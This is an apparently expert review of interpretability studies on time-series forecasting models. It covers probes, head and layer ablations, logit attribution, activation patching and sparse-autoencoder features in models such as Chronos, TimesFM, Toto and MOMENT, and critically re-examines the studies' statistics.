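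Bai concludes that the models encode the type of history and the true effect, but that their forecasts use neither. The first claim is well supported, though least-squares statistics of the raw histories predict both even better, with 99.8% accuracy for the type and an R² of 0.997 for the effect. As he notes, the encoder preserves this information and need not have calculated the effect itself. The second claim goes too far, because forecasts from randomised histories are fairly close to the true effect, so the models do use information about it. They seem not to use the information that a history is confounded, which should lead them to correct the estimate. They also appear to lack a good linear representation of how large the correction should be.

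Bai also tested whether the models fail to use information they are given. He built pairs of simulations in which the covariate and the outcome have the same joint distribution but the covariate's effect differs. Without the confounder, no method can distinguish the two simulations, so giving the same answer for both is not a mistake. The effect can be calculated once a model also receives the confounder's past and future values. With these values, least squares recovers the whole difference between the two effects, while Chronos-2 recovers 75% of it and TiRex-2 34%. The models' shortfall against least squares cannot be due to missing information, unlike their shortfall against an observer that knows the law.

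Bai set the thresholds for classifying the models' behaviour before running any of the models, and reported his later changes. Three models depended on the association more strongly than his main categories allowed, so he recorded the official result as "unclassified" and marked his own label for it as exploratory. This makes it less likely that he chose the criteria to fit the results.

Bai also reduced the problem by fine-tuning Chronos-2 on 3,000 synthetic series with randomised covariates. In one version, the difference between the two estimates fell by about 80%. Bai suggests that so little training is enough because the encoder already has the information and only the readout is wrong. But the training also changed the encoder, since the R² for the size of the bias rose from about zero to 0.24. Repeating the training with a frozen encoder, so that only the output stage can change, would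 show how much of the improvement comes from using information that was already there.

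## Removing layers and attention heads

A probe can recover a property that the forecast doesn't use. Removing part of the network tests whether the forecast needs that part. Earlier, Wiliński and colleagues removed long blocks of similar layers from MOMENT and Chronos, which often raised the error sharply. In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026, International Conference on Machine Learning spotlight), Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues removed smaller parts, down to single attention heads, from five TSFMs. In three of them, more than a quarter of the heads could be removed with a rise in error of about 4–6%. They also traced one common behaviour, copying from the history, to a few heads.

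### What was removed, and what replaced it

A transformer layer contains several attention heads. Each head computes its own attention weights and adds a vector to the residual stream. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token separately and adds another vector. Bao and colleagues removed heads, MLPs or both by setting their outputs to zero. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) applies the same kind of test to single features of a sparse autoencoder.

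| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 200 million | 20 | 16 |
| Chronos-T5 base | 200 million | 12 | 12 |
| Chronos-Bolt base | 205 million | 12 | 12 |
| Toto 1.0 | 151 million | 12 | 12 |
| Moirai 1.1 base | 91 million | 12 | 12 |

The main test data were the 97 tasks of GIFT-Eval. Chronos-T5 is slow, so most of its ablations used simulated chaotic systems from the dysts collection. The pretraining data for both Chronos models included GIFT-Eval data, so their forecasts on it are not zero-shot.

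Zeroing a head's output can disrupt later layers even if the head carries no useful information about the series. Suppose a head writes about 5 in one dimension for every series, varying by only 0.1. Later layers were trained with that 5 present, so they may work poorly without it. Mean ablation would replace the output with its average, 5, and so remove only the variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes resample ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats zeroing as the harsher method because it can push later components outside their normal range.

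Zeroing can also be too mild. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places every replacement value on a scale where +1 is the component's normal output and −1 is its output for a contrasting input. If a component outputs 4 for rising series and 2 for falling ones, zeroing it on a rising series puts it at −3, well beyond the −1 that signals a fall. If the outputs are 0.2 and −1.8, zeroing puts it at +0.8, which leaves the signal for a rise almost intact. Bao and colleagues replaced outputs only with zeros, so their ablations may have removed much more from some components than from others.

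### How much can go before forecasts fail

To compare layers, Bao and colleagues calculated the Spearman distance (one minus the rank correlation) between the original and ablated forecasts, using about 2,000 windows and at most the first 64 forecast steps. This distance depends only on the order of the values, so it is zero if a shop's forecast changes from 200, 210, 220 to 20, 21, 22. For the main results, they therefore used two measures of forecast error, MASE and CRPS, and took the geometric mean over the 97 tasks.

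Removing middle layers generally did the least harm, while the first and last layers mattered most. In TimesFM-2.5, removing all 16 heads from layer 10 (counting from 0) barely changed the MASE on nearly every task, but removing all the heads from layer 0 raised it by at least 25% on almost every task.

The pattern has exceptions. Removing a layer's heads did the least harm in layer 2 of Chronos-Bolt and in layers 2, 9, 10 and 11 of Toto. Layer 11, Toto's final layer, mixes information between variates, so it has little to mix when a series has only one, which may explain why its heads matter less.

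The models also differed in how much they depend on their MLPs. Chronos-Bolt kept its accuracy after losing half of them, while Toto and TimesFM-2.5 were much more sensitive. But Chronos-Bolt is an encoder-decoder with two stacks of layers, and the paper counts only 12 layers for it. The paper also removes cross-attention, through which the decoder reads from the encoder. The percentages therefore seem to refer to the decoder alone. If so, the encoder that processes the history was left intact, which makes the comparison with decoder-only models uneven.

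The table shows the larger ablations. A task counts as clearly worse if its MASE rose by 5% or more. The last column gives the minimum number of such tasks, because the paper's "resilient" and "improved" categories may overlap.

| Model | Removed | MASE | CRPS | Tasks clearly worse (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 28% of heads, 2 MLPs | +6.1% | +5.9% | at least 52 |
| Toto 1.0 | 29% of heads | +3.5% | +3.6% | at least 26 |
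| Toto 1.0 | 29% of heads, 1 MLP | +8.5% | +8.7% | at least 51 |
| Toto 1.0 | 43% of heads | +10.1% | +10.0% | at least 57 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% of heads, 6 MLPs | +4.2% | +0.2% | at least 38 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% of heads, 6 MLPs | +10.7% | +6.4% | at least 57 |

Removing components from TimesFM-2.5 clearly worsened performance on more than half the tasks, although average error rose by only 6%. A component can therefore look redundant on average and still matter for particular series. *Less is More* (2025), a study of pruning, likewise found that the redundant parts of a TSFM differ between datasets.

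The effect of removing heads also depends on the error measure. Removing 29% of Toto's heads lowered its normalised root mean squared error by 38% but raised its MASE. Root mean squared error depends heavily on the largest misses, so the ablation may have prevented a few extreme forecasts while making ordinary ones slightly worse.

The table supports a weaker claim than the lay summary of *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, which describes the results as strong evidence that TSFMs can be much smaller without losing performance. Removing 28% of TimesFM-2.5's heads and two MLPs leaves 18 of its 20 MLPs in place and still increases the error.

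A component that is hard to remove may also be easy to compress. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* approximates the large matrices in Chronos with products of thinner ones, which cut inference time by 65% and memory by 81% without loss of accuracy. Early layers were the easiest to compress, but Bao and colleagues found them among the hardest to remove. Both findings can be true if an early layer performs an essential but simple operation.

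### Choosing heads by their weights

To choose heads, Bao and colleagues looked at how each one computes its attention weights. For every token, a head computes a query, q, and a key, k_i. If all keys have the same length, the weight on token i is proportional to

exp(−‖q − k_i‖² / 2τ)

where τ is a constant. The head therefore averages information from past moments and gives more weight to those that resemble the present one. Suppose three past moments were followed by sales of 10, 20 and 60. A "sharp" head with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would produce 10.6, essentially a copy of the first outcome. A "diffuse" head with equal weights would produce 30, the average. Real heads average vectors instead of sales figures, but the distinction is the same.

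The score they used for ranking heads is the stable rank of the matrix that compares queries with keys:

stable rank = (σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1²

The σ's are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. The largest is σ_1. Values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, so one direction dominates. Values of 2, 2 and 2 give a stable rank of 3. Within a layer, the researchers removed heads in order of stable rank until the benchmark error had risen by about 1%.

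The researchers call this strategy intrinsic because the ranking needs only the model's weights. But some layers did better when heads with a high stable rank were removed first, others when heads with a low stable rank were, and the researchers found no consistent rule. They used GIFT-Eval's test set to choose the order for each layer, the most expendable layers and the number of heads to remove. They then reported the final errors on the same test set, so the errors in the table are probably somewhat optimistic.

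Bao and colleagues attribute the inconsistent order to differences in key length, which the stable rank doesn't capture. Another reason could be that the stable rank ignores the matrix's overall size. Multiplying every singular value by ten leaves it unchanged but makes the attention much sharper.

A control experiment removed the same number of heads at random. In the plotted examples from TimesFM-2.5, random removal destroyed the forecasts, while ranked removal preserved the seasonal pattern even with 51% of heads gone. This suggests that the choice of heads matters, but the paper does not report average errors for random removal, which would show how much.

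### Heads that copy from the history

TSFMs often repeat a stretch of their history almost exactly, which Bao and colleagues call context parroting. In Chronos-T5, they found sharp heads whose attention moves through the history in step with the forecast. If the first forecast step attends to day 100, the next attends to day 101, and so on, as one would expect if the model were copying.

Removing the 46 heads (32%) with the most diffuse attention preserved the copying, so losing heads does not always stop it. Removing a single head with sharp attention, head 10 in layer 4, broke up the forecasts for a monthly series and a chaotic system. This may have happened only because that head writes an unusually large vector. The evidence also consists of example plots, in which the model extended short forecasts to 512 steps by feeding its own outputs back in, so a small initial error could have grown.

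Sharp heads did not control every behaviour. Chronos-T5 forecast a nearly constant average for a daily solar series, and still did so after a sharp head was removed.

Bao and colleagues also looked for induction heads, a kind of copying head known from language models. They gave Chronos-T5 a sequence of 32 random tokens repeated four times, and checked which heads attended to the current token's previous occurrence and raised the probability of the correct token. Of the 144 heads, 12 passed this test and 10 were sharp, but only two were in both groups. Bao and colleagues consider this overlap better than chance, but two random groups of these sizes would share at least two heads about one time in five. The sharp heads seem to copy patterns in a way that a test with random tokens mostly doesn't detect.

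In a small version of Chronos-Bolt, fewer heads moved through the history in this way. Many instead attended to one fixed patch or to a special token at the end of the input. On a chaotic series, the model mostly repeated its own earlier output rather than the history. In one layer, the head that moved through the history was among those whose removal hurt performance most, while removing the fixed-patch heads did little harm, perhaps because several did the same job.

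### Reading each component's contribution to the output

Direct logit attribution measures what a component adds to the output without removing it. The final hidden state is the sum of the token's initial vector h_0 and all the updates u_1, u_2, … from heads and MLPs. If the output layer is a matrix W, the output is also a sum:

output = h_0W/s + u_1W/s + u_2W/s + …

Here s is the number by which the model divides the final state to normalise it. It depends on all the updates together, so researchers keep it at its value from the normal run, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does for a language model. If s is 4, two components with values of 6 and 2 before normalisation contribute 1.5 and 0.5.

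In Chronos-T5, each contribution contains one number per bin. For each bin, these numbers add up to the logit, the score that the model turns into a probability. If a head adds 2 to the logit for 250 sales and nothing to the logit for 200, it multiplies the odds of 250 against 200 by e², or about 7.4. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit first.

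Bao and colleagues applied the method only to Chronos-T5, mainly by passing the whole hidden state after each decoder layer to the output layer. The early layers produced several possible continuations, some of which did not connect with the history. The middle layers spread the probabilities over many bins, and the last layer produced a single forecast. On 117 windows of chaotic data, stopping after a later middle layer gave no better forecasts than stopping after an earlier one.

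These results don't show that the middle layers do nothing. The output layer was trained on final hidden states, so earlier states may contain information in a form it cannot use. Ahmad and colleagues note that direct attribution becomes less reliable further from the output. They also found that the outputs of heads in the middle layers had a higher "entropic rank", which they interpret as a sign of redundancy. But by their own definition, a higher rank means that the heads' outputs point in more varied directions, which suggests less redundancy.

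Attribution works differently for models that output patches or quantiles. If the output layer is linear, each component adds a curve over the future steps to the forecast, with a separate curve for each quantile. Subtracting a component's curve for the 10% quantile from its curve for the 90% quantile shows how much it widens the forecast interval. These contributions are in normalised units.

If a model uses an arcsinh transformation, as Toto 2.0 does, contributions add up only on the transformed scale. Two contributions of 1 together give sinh(2), or about 3.6 standard deviations, although each alone would give about 1.2. If the output stage contains a nonlinear network, contributions do not add up exactly, and researchers need an approximation such as the Jacobian. If the model outputs a mixture distribution, the method gives contributions to the mixture's parameters, which do not translate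 directly into a change in the forecast.

### When other components compensate

If removing a head barely changes the forecast, the head may have done nothing, or another component may have made up for its loss. McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer, and some MLPs that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. For most layers and prompts, removing a layer changed the answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed to it.

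The difference between a head's direct effect on the output and the effect of removing it gives an estimate of how much other components compensate. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the other components made up about 0.3.

They need not have switched to a new role. Suppose one head adds 10 sales to a forecast, and a later MLP always subtracts 40% of whatever that head adds. Together they add 6. Removing the head also removes the MLP's subtraction of 4, so the forecast falls by 6 instead of 10. Ahmad and colleagues found this kind of standing opposition in four language models. They varied the strength λ of a central signal and measured the contribution E of later components:

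E = c + γλ

Here c is a constant, and a negative γ means that the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. This proportion may not hold more generally, because the researchers selected the components for their connection with the words for true and false. The lines also predicted responses at intermediate strengths left out of the fit.

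The word "redundant" in Bao and colleagues' results has the same problem. A head whose removal does little may be idle, duplicate another head, or have its output counteracted by a later component. Removing more heads at once can reveal duplicates. In Toto, removing 29% of heads raised the error by 3.5%, and removing another 14% brought the increase to 10.1%. The error may have grown faster because the remaining heads had been compensating for those removed earlier, or because the researchers removed the less important heads first. Measuring the direct contributions of Chronos-T5's remaining heads before and after an ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

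### Swapping activations in a vowel classifier

Activation patching keeps a component but replaces its output with the one it produced for another series. Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, used it on a small network trained to recognise nine speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. The network has three layers of eight heads each and reads 25 time steps with 12 channels. It classified 97.57% of 370 test recordings correctly.

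They chose two recordings of the same speaker. The network assigned the correct speaker a probability of nearly 100% for one recording but only 10.7% for the other. They ran the network on the first recording, saved the heads' outputs, and inserted some of them while the network processed the second.

| Outputs inserted | Rise in the correct speaker's probability |
|---|---|
| All heads in layer 0 | 0.89 |
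| All heads in layer 1 | 0.87 |
| All heads in layer 2 | 0.82 |
| Layer 0, head 6 | 0.68 |
| Best single head in layer 1 | 0.18 |
| Best single head in layer 2 | 0.13 |
| Layer 0, head 6, best single time step | 0.06 |

Patching any one of the eight heads in layer 0 raised the correct speaker's probability by at least 0.25. Since several heads can each substantially correct the mistake, removing one of them from a correct run might have little effect. The time steps did not act independently. For head 6, the effects of patching the 25 steps separately add up to 0.43, while patching them all together had an effect of 0.68. When the researchers combined the best patches across heads and steps, the first five raised the probability to 0.54, but adding the sixth lowered it to 0.48.

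Inserting a whole layer's outputs from a confidently classified recording transfers a lot of information about that recording, so a large effect is unsurprising. Using donor recordings from other speakers would test whether the model's answer changes to match the donor. The time steps are also hard to interpret, because step 16 of one recording may not fall in the same part of the vowel as step 16 of the other. The researchers padded short recordings with zeros to 25 steps, so the strong influence they found at steps 21 to 24 could partly reflect a recording's length.

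They repeated the experiment with a misclassified recording of another speaker. Layer 0 again had the largest effect, 0.67, but the most influential head was now head 3 instead of head 6, with a rise of only 0.19. Both experiments used the same dataset and the same trained network.

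## Sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5 and MOMENT

An attention head can have several functions, so removing a head may disrupt how the model handles trends, cycles and level shifts all at once. Sparse autoencoders offer smaller components to remove. Three papers applied them to TSFMs for the 2026 ICLR workshop *Time Series in the Age of Large Models*, which limited research papers to four pages.

*Dissecting Chronos*, by Anurag Mishra, is the most detailed of the three. In 392 tests, Mishra removed one feature at a time from Chronos-T5-Large, and the forecasts got worse every time. Mishra concludes that the model uses every feature tested. But the published numbers suggest that much of the added error comes from inserting the autoencoder, whichever feature is removed.

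### Keeping the 64 strongest features

Chronos-T5-Large has 710 million parameters, 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, and its hidden states contain 1,024 numbers. Mishra trained a separate SAE at each of six points: encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23 (the last, counting from 0), decoder blocks 11 and 23, and the cross-attention output in decoder block 11. Each is a TopK SAE, which computes

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc, k)

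ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the hidden state and ĥ its reconstruction. The encoder matrix W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, and the b's are fixed offsets. Each SAE has 8,192 features with k = 64, so fewer than 1% are active for any one token. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ.

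Suppose a hidden state is (4, 3, 1), the offsets are zero, and the dictionary has four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions, the scores are 4, 3, 1 and 2.6. With k = 2, the SAE keeps the two largest scores, 4 and 3, and reconstructs the state as (4, 3, 0). The value in the last dimension is lost even though no feature has been removed.

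A dictionary eight times as large as the hidden state makes sense if the network stores many features in superposition. In block 5, however, only 4.8% of the features (about 390) were active, fewer than the state's 1,024 dimensions, so this SAE provides no evidence of superposition there. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, likewise found no evidence of strong superposition in PatchTST, a much smaller forecaster.

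### Labelling features with synthetic series

To label the features, Mishra generated series with known trends, seasonality, level shifts, frequencies and noise, and correlated each feature's activation with these properties. For example, if a feature's activations are 0 and 1 on two series without an upward shift, and 3 and 4 on two series with one, its correlation with upward shifts is 0.95. A feature stays "unknown" if its highest correlation is below a threshold, whose value the paper does not state.

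The table shows the number of features with each label. CA is the cross-attention output in decoder block 11.

| Label | Encoder 5 | Encoder 11 | Encoder 23 | Decoder 11 | CA | Decoder 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonality | 12 | 45 | 1,439 | 33 | 91 | 64 |
| Upward level shift | 66 | 1,024 | 1,097 | 28 | 37 | 28 |
| Downward level shift | 46 | <10 | 210 | 14 | 26 | 60 |
| Upward trend | 48 | 220 | 228 | 13 | 12 | 37 |
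| Downward trend | 11 | 16 | 89 | <10 | 13 | 32 |
| High frequency | 97 | 91 | 668 | 16 | <10 | 24 |
| Low frequency | 10 | <10 | 456 | 83 | 82 | 93 |
| Low volatility | 14 | 28 | 138 | 33 | 43 | 94 |
| High volatility | 68 | 268 | 260 | <10 | 13 | 14 |
| Noise | 32 | 413 | 315 | 24 | 17 | <10 |
| Share labelled | 4.9% | 25.8% | 59.8% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Of the 49,152 features, 82.8% have no label. Mishra interprets the labeled features as a hierarchy, with simple frequency features early in the encoder, change-detection features in the middle, and a varied set of concepts at the end.

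This richness may mostly reflect how many features are active in each SAE. The share of active features is 4.8% in block 5, 23.3% in block 11 and 54.0% in block 23, almost the same as the shares with labels. A feature that never activates can't correlate with anything, so most of the unlabelled encoder features may be inactive. Almost every active feature also seems to get a label, which would mean that the threshold is low and the labels give little information about what a feature does. The labelled shares are slightly higher than the active ones, perhaps because Mishra measured the two on different data.

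A feature can also correlate with a concept's labels because it responds to something simpler. Suppose a shop's daily sales jump from 160 to 240 halfway through the history. Chronos-T5 divides by the mean of 200, so the values change from 0.8 to 1.2. A feature that responds to any value above 1 would follow the jump perfectly without detecting a change, and it would also be active in the second half of a rising line. Correlating the labels with the token values themselves would give an input baseline. This baseline might also help explain why block 11 has 1,024 features for upward shifts but fewer than ten for downward ones, since forecasting doesn't obviously require tracking upward shifts so much more closely.

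Mishra describes the labelling as heuristic. The share of labelled features rose from 15.3% to 17.2% when Mishra improved the classifier.

### Removing one feature, then many

To remove a feature, Mishra sets its strength to zero, decodes the remaining features, and puts the result in place of the original hidden state. The score is

ΔCRPS = CRPS with the feature removed − CRPS of the untouched model

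The tests used the ETT electricity transformer data and forecasts of 64 steps. In the main sweep, Mishra removed 64 features from each of the three encoder blocks, using 256 windows and four sampled forecasts per window. A larger sweep of block 23 covered 200 features, with 1,024 windows and eight sampled forecasts per window. Both sweeps took features with a high decoder norm (the length of their dictionary direction) first.

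Mishra also used progressive ablation, removing features cumulatively (one, then two, then four, and so on). The last column of the table gives the total CRPS with one feature removed and with all of them removed.

| Block | Features | Mean ΔCRPS | Median | Largest | Standard deviation | Progressive ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
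| 23 | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| 23, larger sweep | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

All 392 values of ΔCRPS are positive. Mishra takes this to mean that each feature holds information the model uses and cannot recover from the other features. Fewer than 392 of the features are probably distinct, because block 23 appears twice. If the 200 features include the original 64, there are 328 distinct features, or 1.3% of the features in these three blocks. Mishra did not remove any decoder features.

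### The cost of inserting the autoencoder

The score compares a model that has an SAE inserted with one that has none. In the small example, removing the second feature changes the original state (4, 3, 1) to (4, 0, 0). The removal accounts for the loss of 3, but the loss of 1 in the last dimension is the SAE's own error and would occur with every feature in place. ΔCRPS therefore has two parts:

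ΔCRPS = (CRPS with the full SAE − CRPS of the untouched model) + (CRPS with the feature removed − CRPS with the full SAE)

The first part is the insertion cost, which is the same for every feature in a block. Only the second part measures the feature.

In the larger sweep of block 23, removing any one of the 200 features raised the CRPS by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Progressive ablation left the CRPS nearly flat, at 3.59 with one feature removed and 3.58 with all 200 removed. If the effects of single removals added up, removing all 200 would have raised it by 474. The SAE was in place at both points, so the effect of inserting it cancels out, and removing the other 199 features changed the CRPS by −0.01.

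The simplest explanation is that inserting the SAE raises CRPS by about 2.37 and these 200 features have almost no effect on the forecast. The untouched model's CRPS would then be about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22, so inserting the SAE would nearly triple it. This is an inference from the published tables. Mishra reports neither the CRPS with the full reconstruction inserted nor the reconstruction error.

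Another explanation, which seems much less likely, is that removing any one feature causes the same failure, after which removing others makes no difference. That would require 200 different features to all be indispensable, and to almost exactly the same degree. However, compensation between features could hide some individual effects.

Inserting the autoencoder by itself worsens the forecast by 2.37, so a positive result for every feature is unsurprising. A feature whose removal improved the forecast by 0.05 would still score +2.32, and a feature with no effect would score +2.37. If Mishra ranked the features by decoder norm alone, some of the 200 may never have been active in the test windows, so setting their strengths to zero would have no effect.

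Mishra could settle this by running the model with the full reconstruction inserted and subtracting that CRPS from each ablated one, as Liu and Xie (2026) do in *TSAE*. Another simple check would be to remove features that are never active in the test windows. If removing those also appeared to raise the CRPS by about 2.37, the increase could not be due to the features.

### Conflicting results for the last encoder block

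The two sweeps of block 23 are hard to reconcile. In the smaller sweep, the largest ΔCRPS was 11.65 and the standard deviation was 2.07, compared with 2.44 and 0.03 in the larger one. The larger sweep used eight times as many sampled forecasts, which should reduce random error by a factor of about 2.8 at most, but the standard deviation fell by a factor of nearly 70. The two sweeps may have used different features or windows, but Mishra doesn't explain the gap. The findings for blocks 5 and 11 come only from the smaller setup, which Mishra calls statistically limited.

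The smaller sweep also contradicts the idea that each feature holds irreplaceable information. Removing one feature from block 23 raised the CRPS by 3.73 on average, but removing all 64 together raised it by at most 2.73, because the total CRPS afterward was 2.73 and the untouched model's CRPS can't be negative.

Mishra notes that progressive ablation of block 23 improved the forecasts, lowering the CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73. The suggested reason is that some features help with other kinds of data but hurt forecasts on ETT, so removing them adapts the model to ETT. However, the model that scored 3.62 already had the SAE inserted and one feature removed. In block 11, the CRPS was 2.61 with one feature removed, and removing any single feature gave worse forecasts than the untouched model. If both tests used the same windows, the untouched model's CRPS must be below 2.61, apart from sampling noise.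 The block 23 forecasts, at 2.73, would then still be worse than the original ones. Removing features may have undone some of the SAE's damage instead of adapting the model to new data.

### What remains of the result for block 11

The error from inserting the SAE cannot explain the steep rise in CRPS in block 11, because the SAE was in place throughout. CRPS rose from 2.61 to 25.32 as Mishra removed 63 more features. It rose similarly in block 5, from 7.05 to 21.54, so some features in these blocks clearly affect the forecast.

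The typical feature may have no effect. If that is true of most of the 64 features, the insertion cost in each block should be close to the median ΔCRPS, which is 0.95 in block 5 and 1.26 in block 11. Mishra measures how unevenly importance is distributed by dividing the largest ΔCRPS by the median, which gives 30.5 for block 11. But if the insertion cost there were 1.20, subtracting it would reduce the largest ΔCRPS to 37.41 and the median to 0.06, for a ratio of more than 600. A small error in the cost would greatly change this corrected ratio, so the published ratio is weak evidence of how unevenly importance is distributed.

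The largest effect is also odd, because removing feature 4616 alone raised the CRPS by 38.61, while removing 64 features left it at only 25.32. The two tests used the same ranking, so feature 4616 was probably among the 64. If so, removing the others as well reduced the error. This can happen when features cancel. Suppose one feature adds 10 along some direction and another subtracts 9, for a total of 1. Removing only the first leaves −9, which is far from normal, while removing both leaves 0, which is close to it. A very large ΔCRPS can therefore come from removing one of two features that cancel, rather than from losing important information.

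The size of the increase also supports this. If the untouched model's CRPS is around 1.2, removing feature 4616 multiplied it by more than 30. Losing information should at worst make a forecaster about as bad as one that never had it, such as a model that repeats the last value. Comparing the ablated forecasts with this naive forecast would show whether the model had only lost information or had started to produce values far outside the normal range. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would be another useful control, because the strongest features also make the largest changes to the hidden state.

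In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder reads the history through the output of the last encoder block, so block 23 carries everything the forecast can use from the history except the scale. This suggests that Mishra is wrong to call the middle of the encoder a computational bottleneck. A flat curve after removing 200 of block 23's 8,192 features shows that those 200 hardly matter, but it doesn't show that the layer is unimportant.

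Mishra also concludes that layers with fewer labelled features are more causally important, but the averages don't follow that order. Block 5 has the fewest labelled features of the three blocks, yet its mean ΔCRPS is 3.05, compared with 5.15 for block 11.

### Does Chronos-T5 rely on detecting changes?

Mishra concludes from these tests that Chronos-T5 relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns when forecasting. Mishra's evidence is that block 11 has the largest ablation effects and that its most common feature label is an upward level shift. But the paper does not report the labels of the features whose removal did the most harm, including feature 4616. About three quarters of the features in block 11 have no label, so these features could easily be among the unlabelled ones.

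A direct test would remove the block 11 features labelled as level shifts and, in a separate run, the same number of other active features with similar strengths. It would then compare the errors on series that contain a shift with those on series that contain only a cycle. If the label is right, removing the shift features should mainly increase the errors on series that contain a shift.

Other work on Chronos-T5 suggests that periodic patterns matter more than Mishra's ablations indicate. Bao and colleagues found attention heads that copy stretches of the history, a natural way to continue a cycle. When Wiliński and colleagues pruned the Chronos encoder, errors rose most on hourly and other high-frequency series, many of which have daily cycles. These studies used other versions or parts of the model. However, Mishra's ablations cover only one model and one family of datasets, so even a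 well-controlled result might not hold for other series.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) already cites Mishra's study as having revealed "causal feature hierarchies" in TSFMs. The evidence for a hierarchy consists of labels for 17.2% of the features and ablations in three layers. For each of these layers, it is unknown how much inserting the autoencoder itself degrades the model's performance.

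### Turning features up and down in MOMENT

Instead of removing features, researchers can change their strength and see whether the forecast changes in proportion. *TimeSAE*, subtitled *Mechanistic Interpretability for Time-Series Foundation Models*, does this with MOMENT-1-large. (A second method has the same name: *TimeSAE* (2026), subtitled *Sparse Decoding for Faithful Explanations of Black-Box Time Series Models*, is a general framework for explaining black-box models.)

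The SAE for MOMENT reconstructs the residual stream with an R² of 0.79 and a sparsity of 99.9%. R² is the share of the variance in the hidden states that the reconstruction preserves:

R² = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean hidden state. An R² of 0.79 leaves 21% of the variance unexplained. Since √0.21 is about 0.46, the typical reconstruction error is nearly half as long as the typical distance between a hidden state and the mean. This could matter a great deal to the forecast, or very little if most of the error lies in directions that later layers ignore. A high R² alone therefore does not guarantee a low insertion cost.

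If the sparsity figure is the share of feature strengths that are zero, about one feature in a thousand is active at a time. That would be about eight in a dictionary of 8,192 features, compared with 64 in Mishra's SAEs. The number of active features is easier to interpret than sparsity, which also depends on the size of the dictionary. For example, eight active features out of 8,000 give a sparsity of 99.9%. Adding 72,000 features that never activate would raise it to 99.99% without simplifying the explanation of any hidden state.

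According to *TimeSAE*, specific features act as "orthogonal control knobs", and adjusting them shifts the forecast predictably and linearly. This kind of test has an advantage over Mishra's if it compares several settings of one feature with the SAE inserted each time, because the error added by inserting the SAE is then the same at every setting and cancels out of the differences.

Linearity itself is weaker evidence than it seems. For a small change along any direction d, the forecast is approximately

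f(h + λd) ≈ f(h) + λJd

where J is the forecast's Jacobian at h. If λ = 0.1 raises a forecast by 2 sales, λ = 0.2 raises it by about 4, and a random direction would also give a straight line. If the intervention takes place just before a linear output stage, the effect is exactly proportional for every direction, however large λ is. To show that a feature is special, researchers would need to find that its line stays straight over a wider range than those of random directions of the same length, or that it changes one property of the forecast and leaves the others alone.

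A linear effect also limits what a feature can control. Each increase in λ adds more of the same curve, Jd, to the forecast. This can change the level, the slope or the amplitude of a cycle with a fixed phase, but not the period. Averaging a forecast with a 24-hour cycle and one with a 12-hour cycle gives a forecast that contains both cycles, not one with an intermediate period. So if a TSFM had only linear features, no single feature could smoothly change a daily cycle into a half-daily one.

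"Orthogonal" can also describe either the feature directions in the hidden state or their effects on the forecast. Perpendicular directions can still have the same kind of effect. For example, if the forecast's gradient with respect to the hidden state is J = (3, 4), unit steps along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) raise the forecast by 3 and 4. For two features to work as separate controls, their effects must differ, so that turning up one changes, say, the slope but not the amplitude.

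*TimeSAE* presents its results as confirming the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the hidden states. Directions that shift a forecast in a useful way support the hypothesis for the properties they change, but they don't show that MOMENT represents all its concepts this way.

### Coherent patterns and the untrained network

*Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, by Divo, Kraus and colleagues, won one of the workshop's three Best Paper Awards. It makes more modest claims than the other two papers. Divo and colleagues report that SAEs find sparse features that align with coherent temporal patterns, and they describe the work as a first step towards interpreting TSFMs without choosing concepts in advance. According to Yıldırım, the model they studied was Chronos-2.

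A feature's alignment with a pattern shows what activates the feature, but not how the feature affects the forecast. The alignment may not even reflect anything the model has learned. Yıldırım cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs can extract seemingly interpretable features from transformers with random weights. An untrained network still passes on much of its input, so if the input contains recurring shapes, an SAE can find them in the hidden states.

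This concern applies especially to models that take patches as input. If hourly demand rises in the morning, a patch covering those hours already contains the rise when it enters Chronos-2, so a "morning rise" feature could come straight from the input.

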